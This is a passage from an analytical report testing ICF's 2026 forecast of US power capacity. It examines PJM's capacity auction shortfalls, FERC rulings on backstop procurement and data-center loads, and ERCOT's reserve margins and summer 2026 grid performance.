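A six-month delay is enough to use up the 20 GW cushion by 2028, because ICF expects developers to add more than twice that much at peak in a single year. The 17% in the last row is how far developers fell short of their planned additions in 2025, though some of the missing plants were only late.

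A negative number means the grid has started using its reserve, which is still some way from a blackout. In the worst case in the table, the national reserve would fall from 15% to about 13%.

Slower demand growth has an equally large effect. If demand grew 2.3% a year, one percentage point below ICF's rate but more than twice the pace since 2022, the 20 GW cushion would nearly triple. The cushion is a small difference between two very large numbers, so nobody can forecast it with much confidence.

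### Energy over the whole year

A grid can have enough capacity at peak and still generate too little energy over the year, particularly when many of its new customers use power day and night. ICF's ranges for yearly output per gigawatt allow a rough check of annual energy. ICF's public figures include no range for wind, so the table uses an assumed 3 TWh per gigawatt, a capacity factor of about 34%.

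| | New capacity | TWh a year per GW | TWh a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solar | 177 GW | 1–3 | 177–531 |
| Gas, if all combined-cycle | 77 GW | 6–8 | 462–616 |
| Onshore wind | 62 GW | 3 | 186 |
| Batteries | 120 GW | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 436 GW | – | 825–1,333 |

ICF forecasts 21% growth in electricity demand, which would require about 900 TWh more a year by 2030. If 40 GW of plants close after running at an average of 40% of capacity, replacing their output takes another 140 TWh a year, for a total of 1,040 TWh. The middle of the range in the table is 1,079 TWh, so the forecast narrowly passes. It would fail if solar performed near the bottom of ICF's range or if many of the gas plants were peakers that seldom run.

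Failing the energy check would be less serious than failing at peak, because existing gas plants can run for more hours. They can't supply extra power on a July evening when every available plant is already running.

Gas makes up only 17% of the new capacity but provides about half of the new energy at the midpoints of ICF's ranges. If turbine shortages delay those plants, the country will burn more fuel in older, less efficient ones.

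### ICF's 2025 scenarios

ICF's previous report showed a much larger cushion. Batra and colleagues put the national reserve margin at around 24% in 2025, nine points above the 15% they considered healthy. On peak demand of 760 GW, that is a cushion of 68 GW, compared with the 26 GW ICF found a year later.

The grid can't have changed that much. A 2% rise in peak demand would use about 17 GW, including the reserve, while the 53 GW that developers added in 2025 would provide about 23 GW at peak if 43% of it counted. Unless a great many plants closed that year, ICF must have changed its method, perhaps by lowering its ratings or by using each region's own reserve requirement. The change in method accounts for roughly 40 GW, twice the cushion that ICF forecasts for 2030.

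Batra and colleagues also modeled what would happen if developers built nothing, and found that by 2028 the country could not meet peak demand. Another scenario included only firm builds and firm retirements, meaning closures that owners had announced or filed for. In that scenario, much of the country fell below its target reserve as early as 2030. By 2040, five grid operators, including PJM, ERCOT and MISO, were together more than 150 GW short.

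These scenarios leave out every plant that developers would propose in response to a shortage, so they are not forecasts. Batra and colleagues wrote that "the U.S. is unlikely to run out of electricity", and they expected grid operators and utilities to refuse new customers first. The 2026 forecast of a small surplus doesn't contradict the 2025 scenarios, because ICF now includes a large amount of future construction that those scenarios left out.

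### Two other national estimates

*The arithmetic of availability* (Sercy and Reed, 2025), published by the Niskanen Center, a think tank in Washington, estimates that the US will add 118 GW of peak capacity by 2030, against a need of 103 to 197 GW. It multiplies the capacity already in the interconnection queues by historical completion rates, then adjusts for fast-track programs, the 2025 tax law and performance at peak.

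Ordinary growth requires 51 GW and data centers require 33 to 109 GW, for a total of 84 to 160 GW before adding a reserve. The reserve in the original estimate works out at about 23%. A 15% reserve would bring the need to 97 to 184 GW, which hardly changes the original conclusion that the country has enough capacity only if demand growth is low.

Sercy and Reed's supply figure is a more serious challenge to ICF. They count 118 GW of additions, 73 GW less than ICF's 191 GW. Only 37 GW of their total comes from gas and nuclear plants, while ICF's gas plants alone would count for about 60 GW at PJM's 2028–29 rating. Using 118 GW in the balance above would leave an excess of 22 GW in 2030 before any plant closed, and retirements at the 2026 pace would turn that into a shortfall of 10 GW. Sercy and Reed don't subtract closures in their own balance, so it is more optimistic on that point than ICF's.

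Historical completion rates may be too low for today's queues, since developers have withdrawn many speculative projects. They are also of little use for predicting projects that enter a queue later and open before 2030, as some batteries could. The 118 GW is therefore better treated as a cautious estimate than a central one.

Sercy and Reed estimate that yearly energy use will grow by 449 to 855 TWh, less than the 900 TWh that ICF's forecast requires. They assumed that energy use grows at the same rate as peak demand. This assumption probably underestimates the growth in energy use if data centers lead it, because they run day and night.

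DOE's July 2025 study reached a far more alarming result by simulating the grid hour by hour, using past weather and plant failures from the same dates. It found that the number of hours with too little power would increase a hundredfold by 2030 if the 104 GW of plants closed, and 34-fold if none did. This method can catch a long winter shortage that a balance of supply and demand at peak would miss.

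DOE was much more pessimistic than ICF because it assumed far less new supply. Its demand assumptions were similar, with 50 GW of growth from data centers and 51 GW from other uses, for a total of 101 GW compared with 106 GW in the balance above. But DOE expected only 209 GW of new capacity by 2030, less than half of ICF's figure, and only 22 GW of that from firm plants. Developers added 53 GW in 2025 and are on course for roughly 60 to 70 GW in 2026, so by the end of 2026 they will probably have built more than half of DOE's total, with four years left.

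Critics make a similar objection to NERC's long-term assessment. In a review published by Earthjustice, Grid Strategies points out that NERC counts only future plants with signed interconnection agreements when it looks for shortages, and argues that many plants now in their final studies will also be running by 2030. Earthjustice is suing DOE over the Campbell orders, so it benefits if shortages look unlikely. But counting only signed projects for a date four years away leaves out batteries and solar farms that developers have time to finish.

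DOE has an interest too, because President Trump ordered the study to help decide where the government should intervene, and DOE issues the orders that keep plants open. The department acknowledged that regional engineering studies could greatly improve its analysis. Its figures are most useful as a warning about what happens if construction slows while plants keep closing at the same pace.

### Why a national surplus can't cover a regional shortage

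Adding up margins across the country assumes that any plant can serve any customer. Suppose one grid has 10 GW to spare, its neighbor is 5 GW short, and the lines between them can carry 2 GW. Together they have a surplus of 5 GW, but the second grid is still 3 GW short.

Real transmission lines are limited in the same way. The eastern, western and Texas grids run separately, with only small links between them, and congestion restricts transfers within each one. Grid Strategies (2026) found that the Northwest had a comfortable margin above its target for summer 2026, but the spare capacity there can't supply a data center in Virginia.

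Regions can still help each other when their worst hours differ. PJM set its record of about 168 GW on 2 July 2026 (Micek, 2026), and EIA's *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record* (2026) reports that ERCOT set its record of 91 GW on 22 July. Different peak days are one reason the regional peaks add up to 829 GW while the country has never used more than about 760 GW at once. With unlimited transmission, planners would need to cover a peak of only about 760 GW. The weaker the links between regions, the closer that requirement gets to 829 GW.

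ICF's regional findings make the national surplus even less useful. If PJM and ERCOT have no excess capacity, all 26 GW is elsewhere, yet those two grids account for about a third of national peak demand and a larger share of its growth. The middle of the country may not have much capacity to spare either. ReliabilityFirst, which oversees reliability in parts of the Midwest and the mid-Atlantic under NERC, projects that MISO's existing and planned plants will fall short of its required reserve starting in 2030.

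## Testing the claim about PJM

PJM's capacity auction is a direct test of ICF's claim because its results show how the accredited capacity PJM needs in a given year compares with the amount suppliers commit to provide. ICF could have used the December 2025 results in its forecast, so the next auction's results, which PJM announced 19 days after the forecast came out, are the better test.

### How the auction works

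Each auction buys capacity for one delivery year, which runs from June through the following May. PJM starts from its reliability requirement, the accredited capacity it needs to meet the one-day-in-ten-years standard. The formula in PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* amounts to

requirement = forecast peak × (1 + reserve margin) × average rating

For 2028–29, the forecast peak is 166.0 GW, the reserve margin is 20%, and the average rating, which converts installed capacity into accredited capacity, is about 78%. PJM therefore needs 156.0 GW of accredited capacity. Some utilities cover their share with their own plants and stay out of the auction, and PJM buys the rest.

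Suppliers offer accredited megawatts at a price per megawatt per day. PJM ranks the offers from cheapest to most expensive and compares them with a demand curve, which sets the most PJM will pay at each level of supply. The curve is highest when supply is well short of the requirement and slopes down as supply passes the requirement. Every accepted supplier receives the price at which the offers meet the curve, even if it asked for less.

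At July's price of $325 per MW-day, 100 MW of accredited capacity earns $11.9 million a year. A gas plant with 100 MW of installed capacity and a 78% rating would earn about $9.3 million, and a solar farm of the same size with a 10% rating would earn about $1.2 million.

PJM currently limits the price with a cap and a floor, which it negotiated with the governors of its 13 states. In April 2026, FERC approved both limits for 2028–29 and 2029–30, finding that they would protect customers while still signaling a need for new plants (Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension*, 2026). For 2028–29, the cap is $325 and the floor is $175, while the demand curve goes up to $555.

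PJM normally holds each auction about three years before the delivery year, to give developers time to build. The auctions have run late since FERC ordered PJM to pause them in a case that began with a 2016 complaint. PJM held July's auction only 23 months before the delivery year.

### Two shortfalls in a row

The results below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) and *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026). The forecast peak and requirement for 2027–28 come from Langbein's *27/28 BRA Results* (2025), a PJM presentation.

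| | 2027–28 | 2028–29 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auction held | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Forecast peak | 164,579 MW | 165,954 MW |
| Reliability requirement | 152,400 MW | 156,013 MW |
| Bought in the auction | 134,478 MW | 138,318 MW |
| Supplied by utilities outside it | 11,299 MW | 10,864 MW |
| Shortfall | 6,517 MW | 6,831 MW |
| Price per MW per day | $333.44 (the cap) | $325.00 (the cap) |
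| Reserve margin (target 20%) | 14.9% | 14.7% |
| New plants and upgrades | 774 MW | 525 MW |
| Capacity bought × price | $16.4 billion | $16.4 billion |

These were the first two auctions in PJM's history in which the whole region fell short. Some reports give the December shortfall as 6,623 MW, which includes 106.5 MW that certain customers had promised to stop using when prices rise.

PJM bought 3.8 GW more in July than in December. Most of the increase came from higher ratings for existing plants, especially gas, and from owners offering capacity they had held back in December. Little of it came from new plants. Higher ratings also raise the requirement, because the formula for the requirement includes the average rating. Higher forecast demand accounts for only about 1.3 GW of the 3.6 GW increase in the requirement.

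The 525 MW of new supply would have covered about 40% of that 1.3 GW even if no plants had closed. Demand response in the auction also fell, from 7.3 GW to 7.0 GW, although the price was at its cap.

### What the shortfall means for outages

PJM says the 6.8 GW shortfall means slimmer reserves and more risk. The capacity it has bought would meet the full reliability standard for a peak of 158.7 GW, about 7.3 GW below the forecast of 166 GW. This does not mean that PJM expects blackouts. It can still serve the forecast peak if enough plants are running that day, but it has less room for breakdowns and extreme weather.

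A 4.4% gap in capacity raises the risk of a shortage by more than 4.4%. In PJM's simulations, a grid that meets its requirement runs short for about 20 minutes in an average year. With 6.8 GW less, it would also run short in every hour when it would otherwise have had less than 6.8 GW to spare. Those hours could include many cold mornings.

PJM bought capacity for 2026–27 based on a forecast peak of 159 GW, which assumed ordinary weather. Demand reached a record of about 168 GW on 2 July 2026, and that evening PJM nearly had to call on customers' backup generators, according to an emergency order from DOE (2026). DOE's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) summarizes a 1 September order that again allowed their use as a last resort. PJM's reserve margin for 2026–27 was almost 19%. If a similar heat wave came in 2028, the margin would be four percentage points lower.

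### ICF's two wordings against the results

According to ICF's press release, PJM has no excess capacity now. Figures for the 2026–27 delivery year, which began in June 2026, support this. PJM's reserve margin for that year was 18.9%, and its documents give the target as either 18.6% or 19.1%. That is a surplus of about 0.5 GW of installed capacity against the lower target, or a deficit of about 0.3 GW against the higher one. Either amount is close to zero on a grid with a peak demand of 159 GW.

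As Utility Dive words the claim, PJM has no spare capacity for demand growth beyond 2027. The July auction also supports this version, because PJM is short of its required reserve for 2028–29 even if it accepts no more customers. The wording is too optimistic about 2027, because the shortfall from the December auction starts in June 2027, earlier than Batra and colleagues had expected.

The auction understates how much capacity exists in the region. Plants with 2.3 GW of installed capacity are committed to sales outside PJM, and another 6.2 GW was excused from the auction or not offered. Much of that 6.2 GW is unlikely to be available all year, because PJM excuses plants that are closing or can't run for the full delivery year. Even with the 3.8 GW that SemiAnalysis would add to PJM's accredited capacity, a gap of 3 GW remains.

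Lower expected demand could do more to close the gap. Jefferies analysts estimated in November that PJM might need to buy as little as 630 MW to fill it, after utilities lowered their forecasts for large loads (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). If lower demand explains the whole change, utilities have cut the forecast peak by about 6.6 GW, or 4%. ICF's claim would still hold, since a grid that is 630 MW short has no spare capacity. But PJM would then be roughly in balance for 2028–29, and another 6.6 GW cut would give it a real surplus.

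### ICF's demand forecast and PJM's own

ICF expects electricity use in PJM to rise 43% from 2026 to 2035. PJM's headline forecast is for peak demand, so the two forecasts aren't directly comparable. In ICF's national forecast, peak demand rises 25% and electricity use rises 39%. At the same ratio, a 43% rise in PJM's electricity use would mean a rise in peak demand of about 28%.

| Forecast for PJM | Period | Total growth | Per year |
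| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICF, electricity use | 2026–2035 | 43% | 4.1% |
| ICF, peak (estimated from its national ratio) | 2026–2035 | 28% | 2.7% |
| PJM, summer peak | next 15 years | 52% | 2.8% |
| PJM, summer peak | next 20 years | 61% | 2.4% |
| PJM, winter peak | next 20 years | 70% | 2.7% |

In January 2026, PJM forecast that its summer peak would rise by about 82 GW, to 239 GW, within 15 years. At a constant annual rate, the peak would rise 29% by 2035, almost the same as in ICF's forecast. PJM's 20-year figure implies growth of only about 1% a year after the first 15 years, so PJM must expect most of the growth early, and its figure for 2035 is probably above 29%. ICF's forecast is therefore no more aggressive than PJM's, and may be less so.

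This agreement only weakly supports ICF's forecast, because ICF has used grid operators' forecasts as a source. Both forecasts also depend heavily on data centers. PJM told FERC that data center demand could grow by 70 GW by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). That is most of the 82 GW, so an error in the data center estimate would undermine most of the forecast. The cuts that utilities made in the autumn of 2026 came too late to be included in either forecast.

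### The cost of data centers

Before the shortages, PJM bought capacity for 2024–25 at a price of only $28.92, for a total of $2.2 billion. Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion cost of the next four auctions to data centers, including $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion for the July auction, as Howland reported.

The monitor usually reruns the auction without data centers' demand, leaves every supply offer unchanged and compares the two bills. Most of the difference comes from the price, because data centers use a small part of PJM's capacity but their demand raises what every customer pays for all of it. The $6.3 billion is equivalent to a price increase of about $125 on everything PJM bought in July.

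The method fairly measures the effect of adding one group of customers to a tight market, but it can't show how plant owners would have behaved if the data centers had never come. With lower prices, some would have closed plants that are still running, and the price would have recovered somewhat. If the monitor put retired plants back into the simulation, the same method would also assign billions of dollars to plant closures, and the costs assigned to each cause could add up to more than the actual bill. The $6.3 billion is also not the amount that data centers added to household bills, because customers whose suppliers own plants or have long-term contracts don't pay the auction price on all their capacity.

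### Disagreement over the causes

After investigating the shortfall in its December auction, PJM attributed it mainly to load growth and said the closure of 54 GW of plants from 2011 to 2023 had made it worse. The auction figures support this view. Between 2026–27 and 2027–28, the requirement rose by 6.3 GW, about 4.8 GW of it because of a higher forecast peak, while the amount PJM bought barely changed, leaving a shortfall of 6.5 GW.

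Demand doesn't explain why supply failed to respond. Critics blame PJM's slow connection studies. PJM says it has fixed them, and that local permits, equipment shortages and financing are holding up about 57 GW of projects whose developers have signed or been offered connection agreements. Since 2020, developers have canceled signed agreements for about 24 GW, more than half of it gas. Equipment that used to take 18 months to arrive now takes three to four years.

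Both sides are partly right, because they are describing different years. PJM acknowledges that plants able to open by June 2027 probably applied between 2015 and 2021, under the old system. The slow queue therefore helped cause the shortfalls in these auctions, even if it no longer holds back the next group of projects. Because PJM runs the queue but doesn't control permits or turbines, it also has a reason to play down the queue and stress the other two.

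PJM is still studying the projects in Transition Cycle 2, the group that follows the one described earlier. In early 2026, the group had 278 projects with 29.8 GW of installed capacity. At PJM's recent ratings, its solar, battery, gas and nuclear projects would count for about 11 GW at peak, more than the whole July shortfall. That assumes developers complete all of them, which has never happened with a group this size.

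Other critics blame the auction itself. Julia Hoos of the research firm Aurora Energy said "the current system doesn’t work to bring online new capacity" or encourage demand response, and warned of "an intervention doom loop" (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*). In FERC's *Docket No. ER26-1556-000*, a commissioner said PJM was in a "constant state of triage" as it ran auctions back to back to catch up.

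The price cap explains little of the July shortfall. PJM simulated the auction without the cap or floor and got a price of $555 in most of the region. It would have bought only 77 MW more, for an extra $13.3 billion. Almost no other capacity was available at any price, because the other rejected offers were winter-only capacity with no summer capacity to match it. The cap mattered more in December, when it led PJM to turn down about 810 MW, an eighth of the shortfall.

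PJM's simulation used the offers that suppliers made under the cap, so it doesn't account for what they would have offered without one. The larger effect may come later, when developers decide whether to build new plants. A gas plant with 1 GW of installed capacity would earn about $65 million a year more at $555 than at $325, which matters to a developer deciding whether to spend $2.5 billion on it. PJM also suspects that the cap encourages owners to sell to neighboring grids that pay more. Exports rose from 1.4 GW for 2026–27 to 2.4 GW for 2027–28, but PJM also changed how it counts exports that year.

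The short notice is harder to get around than the cap. PJM estimates that its reference gas plant now takes 44 months to develop, up from 24, so a developer who first saw the price in July 2026 would finish too late for a delivery year starting in June 2028. A higher price could still keep old plants open or attract batteries and demand response.

### The backstop auction

PJM's rules require a special auction after three regular auctions in a row fall well short. PJM decided to hold one without waiting for the third. In May 2026, it moved the special auction from 2027 to September 2026. Its board chair, Paula Conboy, justified the change by saying that waiting posed "a heightened reliability risk" (Acharya, 2026, *PJM moves up ‘backstop’ reliability auction to September*).

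PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) sets out the original plan. PJM would buy up to 6,831 MW of new accredited capacity, minus any that large customers and utilities had already secured through their own contracts or plans. Only new generation, storage, demand response and small local resources could compete. Contracts would run until May 2043, which is 15 years for a plant ready in June 2028. PJM would choose the plants that could start soonest, then the cheapest among them, and pay each one the price it had offered. The average price could not exceed $555.

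Each winner would still sell its capacity in the regular auctions, and its contract would make up the difference. If a battery had a $500 contract and the regular price was $325, customers would pay its owner the remaining $175. If the regular price rose to $600, the owner would pay back $100. At the maximum average price and the current cap, 6,831 MW would cost customers about $570 million a year on top of the regular auction price.

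The plan might add little capacity for 2028–29, because it allows plants to open as late as June 2032 and would give winners no priority in the connection queue. An owner who is late would pay a penalty of 20% of the contract price and lose the contract after three years. PJM could therefore sign enough contracts to meet its target in 2027 and still be short of capacity in 2028.

Most of the dispute is about who pays. PJM wanted to divide the cost among areas according to their forecast demand growth and let local utilities assign it to customers. Where states had no rules for charging data centers, PJM would have billed everyone in the area, including households. Electricity suppliers would also have had to post $1.5 million in collateral for each megawatt assigned to them, or about $10 billion for the full target.

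On 29 September FERC accepted the plan but suspended it for five months while it examined the cost allocation, the collateral and the terms for utilities that leave PJM. It also encouraged PJM to file a new version (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Accepts and Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Procurement Proposal*). FERC's chair called the situation a "mess", and PJM postponed the bidding that was due to open the next day (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). DOE then urged PJM to track which data centers are delayed or canceled, so that the customers responsible for new plants pay for them (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

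PJM filed its new version on 29 October. It lowers the collateral and bases each area's share on how much its large loads are expected to grow between the summer of 2026 and 2028–29, based on growth that local utilities report as firm. PJM would recalculate the target before buying anything. Bidding would run from 1 to 28 March 2027, with results on 10 May, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026). FERC had not announced a decision on this version by early December.

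ICF's analysts considered the new version less risky for utilities. It also gives utilities a reason to report less growth, because areas that report less pay a smaller share. That incentive may explain some of the fall in the target from 6,800 MW toward 630 MW, although utilities that had counted speculative data centers would be right to remove them. If utilities cut too much, PJM will buy too little capacity and the whole region will be short in 2028.

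### Cutting off data centers first

PJM's other plan would have reduced the need for new capacity rather than buying more. A new data center could have connected without bringing its own power supply, provided PJM could cut it off before other customers when the grid was short (Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two*, 2026). On the invented grid, the 0.5 GW data center that left planners 75 MW short could then have connected safely, because it would switch off or run its own generators on the July evening, and the peak that planners must cover would stay at 10 GW.

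Data centers would have lost computing time or paid for backup power. Customers who could supply new capacity would have avoided the condition.

In October FERC rejected all but two small parts of the plan. According to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, FERC found that PJM was intruding on the states' authority to regulate service to retail customers, and that the plan appeared to discriminate against large loads without matching generation.

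The market monitor had asked FERC to declare a stricter rule, under which PJM may add large data centers only when it has the transmission and capacity to serve them reliably. FERC unanimously denied the complaint, finding that the monitor had not shown that PJM's existing rules were unjust or that PJM was breaking them (NYSRC's *FERC Denies PJM IMM Large Loads Complaint*, 2026). After the two decisions, PJM has no approved rule that would let it turn away a data center for lack of capacity or, as a condition of connecting it, cut it off before other customers.

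But in June, FERC (2026) ordered PJM to justify its rules for large loads or change them. The same month, it approved a fast track for power plants of at least 250 MW that can open within three years, limited to ten applications a year for two years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects*). Twenty such plants would have at least 5 GW of installed capacity in total, though few could be ready by the summer of 2028.

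On 16 November PJM proposed another change. It would study new plants and large loads together and cut the expected time for the interconnection process from two years to one. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026) adds that developers and data centers would have to show earlier that they have the money and are ready to build. The plan also includes new kinds of transmission service for data centers. If FERC approves the plan, better screening of data centers could improve PJM's demand forecast well before faster studies lead to any new plants.

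## Testing the claim about Texas

PJM's auction compares supply with a fixed requirement, but ERCOT has no capacity auction and no binding reserve margin, so ICF must have chosen its own minimum for Texas. Readers can check ICF's claim against ERCOT's prices and reserve report, and against how the grid performed in the summer of 2026.

### How scarcity pays for new plants

Texas plants earn most of their money by selling energy, so a plant that stands ready all year but rarely runs earns little. Every few minutes, ERCOT picks the cheapest offers that meet demand, and the most expensive offer it accepts sets the price for all of them. When few plants remain in reserve, ERCOT's rules push the price above any plant's fuel cost, up to a cap of $5,000 per megawatt-hour (MWh). Revenue from these few high-priced hours is supposed to cover the costs of plants that don't earn enough during the rest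 of the year.

At July's auction price, a 100 MW gas plant in PJM would earn about $9.3 million a year for being available. If the same plant were in Texas and cost $50 per MWh to run, it would have to run for about 19 hours a year at the price cap to earn that much after running costs. At $378 per MWh, the highest real-time price on the day of the 2026 demand record, it would have to run for more than 280 hours.

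Wamsted and Feaster (2026), in *Despite record summer demand, solar, storage kept ERCOT prices low*, counted five days from June through September 2026 when the day-ahead price in Texas topped $125 per MWh, compared with 75 days in 2023. They work for IEEFA, a think tank that favors renewables, but the prices are public. These low prices suggest that Texas had capacity to spare in most hours of the summer, and they give developers little reason to build gas plants for 2028.

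The state has tried to make up for that. CBS News' *Texas' power grid could fall short of demand by 2026, ERCOT says* describes the Texas Energy Fund, a $10 billion program of public loans for new gas plants. In July 2026 the Public Utility Commission of Texas also approved a new payment for plants that stand in reserve in case demand is higher than expected or wind and solar output is lower.

Prices could rise quickly if demand grew faster than supply. EIA's *Fossil generation could rise with faster-than-expected growth in data center power demand* (2026) reports that in the agency's high-growth scenario, with no extra power plants, the average Texas price for 2027 rose by 79%, compared with 4% in PJM. One reason is that ERCOT can import little power.

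### What the reliability standard requires

In 2024 the Texas commission adopted a reliability standard with three limits on outages caused by a lack of supply. In simulations, such outages must happen no more than once every ten years on average. They must also last less than 12 hours and be small enough for utilities to rotate among customers, though the standard allows a small chance of exceeding these last two limits.

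ERCOT must test the grid against the standard at least every three years, starting with 2026 and 2029. *NERC & ERCOT Reliability Assessments* (Warnken and Olson, 2026) explains that if the grid fails, ERCOT has to propose changes to the market. The standard doesn't oblige anyone to build a plant or buy capacity, whereas a shortfall in PJM leads to a purchase.

The first test is late because ERCOT is still revising its demand forecast. Until it finishes, Texas has no official assessment of whether its grid will have enough capacity in 2029.

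### How the reserve report works

The closest substitute is ERCOT's Capacity, Demand and Reserves report, which forecasts reserve margins for the next five years. The newest edition is from December 2025. ERCOT skipped the May 2026 edition and warned in August that the next one, due in December, could be late too. The calculation has three steps:

1. ERCOT adds up existing plants and the planned ones that meet its criteria. A planned plant needs a signed connection agreement, money set aside for the connection and an instruction to the utility to start building it. Gas plants also need air permits. Wind and solar count at their ELCC.
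2. It forecasts demand in normal weather and adds the new large loads that utilities report. Some have signed agreements. Others have only an officer letter, in which the utility attests that it expects the customer to connect.
3. It subtracts demand response and other demand that it can interrupt, and compares the rest with supply.

The report applies a stricter standard of proof to power plants than to data centers. A 2023 state law requires ERCOT to include the loads that utilities report. Texas RE oversees reliability in Texas under NERC. Its *Capacity, Demand, and Reserves Report* attributes a decline in reserve margins to changes in the accounting rules, including stricter criteria for plants and lower credit for renewables.

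ERCOT calculates the margin for two hours of the day. For summer 2026, it expected demand of 94.2 GW in the hour ending at 5 p.m. and 81.4 GW in the hour ending at 9 p.m. The later hour is riskier even though demand is 13 GW lower, because solar output falls by much more. On 22 July, solar farms supplied 28.7 GW at 6 p.m., and within three hours other plants had to replace nearly all of it.

Texas RE's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* also puts the greatest summer risk at about 9 p.m. and finds no shortage of capacity on summer afternoons. New data centers, which run day and night, add to that evening risk.

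### Summer 2028 under different demand forecasts

The December report gave a reserve margin of 18.3% for the hour of highest demand in summer 2026. In its main scenario, margins fall each year and drop below zero in 2028, according to Sierra Club's *Texas Transmission Series Part 1* (2026).

The next table recalculates the 2028 margin for the hour of highest demand, using demand figures from Warnken and Olson. An 18.3% margin on 94.2 GW of demand implies about 111.4 GW of supply, ignoring interruptible demand. The table keeps supply at that level through 2028, which is pessimistic because developers are still adding solar and batteries.

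| Summer 2028 | ERCOT's forecast | With half the officer-letter loads | With signed agreements only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand without new large loads | 88.7 GW | 88.7 GW | 88.7 GW |
| Large loads with signed agreements | 15.3 GW | 15.3 GW | 15.3 GW |
| Large loads with officer letters | 16.8 GW | 8.4 GW | 0 GW |
| Peak demand | 120.9 GW | 112.5 GW | 104.1 GW |
| Supply, held at the 2026 level | 111.4 GW | 111.4 GW | 111.4 GW |
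| Reserve margin | −8% | −1% | +7% |

Leaving out customers without signed agreements turns a shortage of 9.5 GW into a surplus of 7.3 GW. A 15% reserve would require another 8.3 GW of supply at peak. Developers could plausibly add that much, since the Sierra Club counted 18.4 GW of solar and 15.7 GW of batteries that had signed agreements and were due by October 2027.

Excluding the officer-letter loads has a slightly larger effect after sunset. It lowers demand in the 9 p.m. hour in 2028 from 108.3 GW to 91.5 GW, which would eliminate any shortage of up to 15% in ERCOT's forecast for that hour.

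Neither version of the forecast is reliable, because some customers with officer letters will sign agreements and build, and some with signed agreements will be late. Nearly all the growth in ERCOT's forecast comes from these large new customers. Without them, peak demand rises only from 86.5 GW in 2026 to 90.2 GW in 2030, or about 1% a year.

ERCOT has been too pessimistic in past reports. ENGIE's *ERCOT Projects Strong Demand Growth and Tight Supply* summarizes the February 2025 report, in which supply fell 6.2% short of peak demand in 2026 under the fastest-growth scenario. Joshua Rhodes of the University of Texas told CBS News that the numbers looked so bad because ERCOT assumed 52 GW of new load in four years.

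### How the grid performed in summer 2026

Demand was generally higher in August than in July, although no day in August beat the record of 91.1 GW set on 22 July. Daily peaks in August averaged 87.8 GW, and all but five exceeded the old record from 2023. *Weekly average load in ERCOT continues near record high* (Mey, 2026) reports that weekly average demand also reached a record 74.5 GW in the week ending 22 August.

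At 6 p.m. on 22 July, gas plants supplied 48% of the power and solar farms 32%, according to EIA. S&P Global found that batteries were still charging during the peak hour because the grid had plenty of reserves. Eli Rubin of EBW Analytics put those reserves at more than 20 GW, according to *Texas Grid Predicts Record Demand as Heat Rises, Wind Power Sags* (Rosenthal and Hast, 2026). The 111.4 GW of supply implied by ERCOT's report would also have exceeded the peak by 20 GW.

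The evening was harder for the grid, with net demand (demand minus wind and solar output) reaching a record 75.7 GW at around 8 p.m., 7.3 GW above the old record, according to Grid Status' *Another Record Bites the Dust* (2026). By then, batteries were supplying 11.4 GW, more than any other source except gas. The real-time price rose only after the batteries started to run down.

The evenings of 23 and 26 August came closer to showing the grid's limits. Modo Energy's *ERCOT*, an analysis of the price spikes on those days, gives the details:

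| | 23 August | 26 August |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gas, coal and other dispatchable capacity out of service | 10.8 GW | 8.7 GW |
| Average wind output in the evening | 9.8 GW | 5.8 GW |
| Highest net demand | just over 75 GW | nearly 76 GW |
| Highest battery output | 7:50 p.m. | 8:05 p.m. |
| Highest real-time price | $561 at 9:00 p.m. | $781 at 10:15 p.m. |

ERCOT's gas, coal and nuclear plants have about 89.7 GW of installed capacity. Subtracting the outages on 23 August leaves 78.9 GW, about 4 GW more than the highest net demand. The true margin without batteries was probably smaller, because heat reduces what gas plants can deliver. Batteries added to this margin, setting an output record of 13.3 GW that day, but they could do so only briefly. The battery fleet usually held about 25 gigawatt-hours during the summer, enough for just under two hours at that rate.

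On 26 August, many batteries started the evening with less energy than usual. Their operators had discharged them in the morning to take advantage of high prices in South Texas, and high midday prices then discouraged recharging. Planners hold a reserve for evenings like this.

ICF's claim that ERCOT currently has no excess capacity is therefore wrong for a summer afternoon but close to right for a late evening with little wind. Another 4 GW of data centers running at 9 p.m. on 23 August would have left the grid dependent on its batteries.

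### Forecasts of Texas demand

ERCOT's forecasts of its own peak vary enormously. The table shows the yearly growth each forecast implies, starting from the 2026 record.

| Forecast | Year | Peak demand | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERCOT, preliminary forecast, April 2026 | 2032 | 368 GW | 26% |
| ERCOT, reserve report, December 2025 | 2030 | 138 GW | 11% |
| The same, without officer-letter loads | 2030 | 110 GW | 5% |
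| Ascend Analytics, 2026 | 2030 | 120 GW | 7% |
| ERCOT, long-term forecast cited by DiGangi | 2035 | 154 GW | 6% |

The 368 GW figure is the sum of what utilities reported under state rules. In its June monthly report, ERCOT (2026) acknowledged that few people in the industry considered the figure credible for market planning. The Texas commission then told ERCOT to base its forecast on the most advanced large loads instead.

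In its February outlook, EIA forecast that electricity use in ERCOT would grow by an average of 10% a year from 2025 to 2027. EIA built ERCOT's latest forecast into its own, so this is not an independent check. Wamsted and Feaster calculate that demand rose only 5.4% in the first nine months of 2026. If growth for the whole year is the same, demand would have to grow by about 15% in 2027 to match EIA's average. EIA cut its 2027 Texas forecast in September, which suggests that it no longer expects this.

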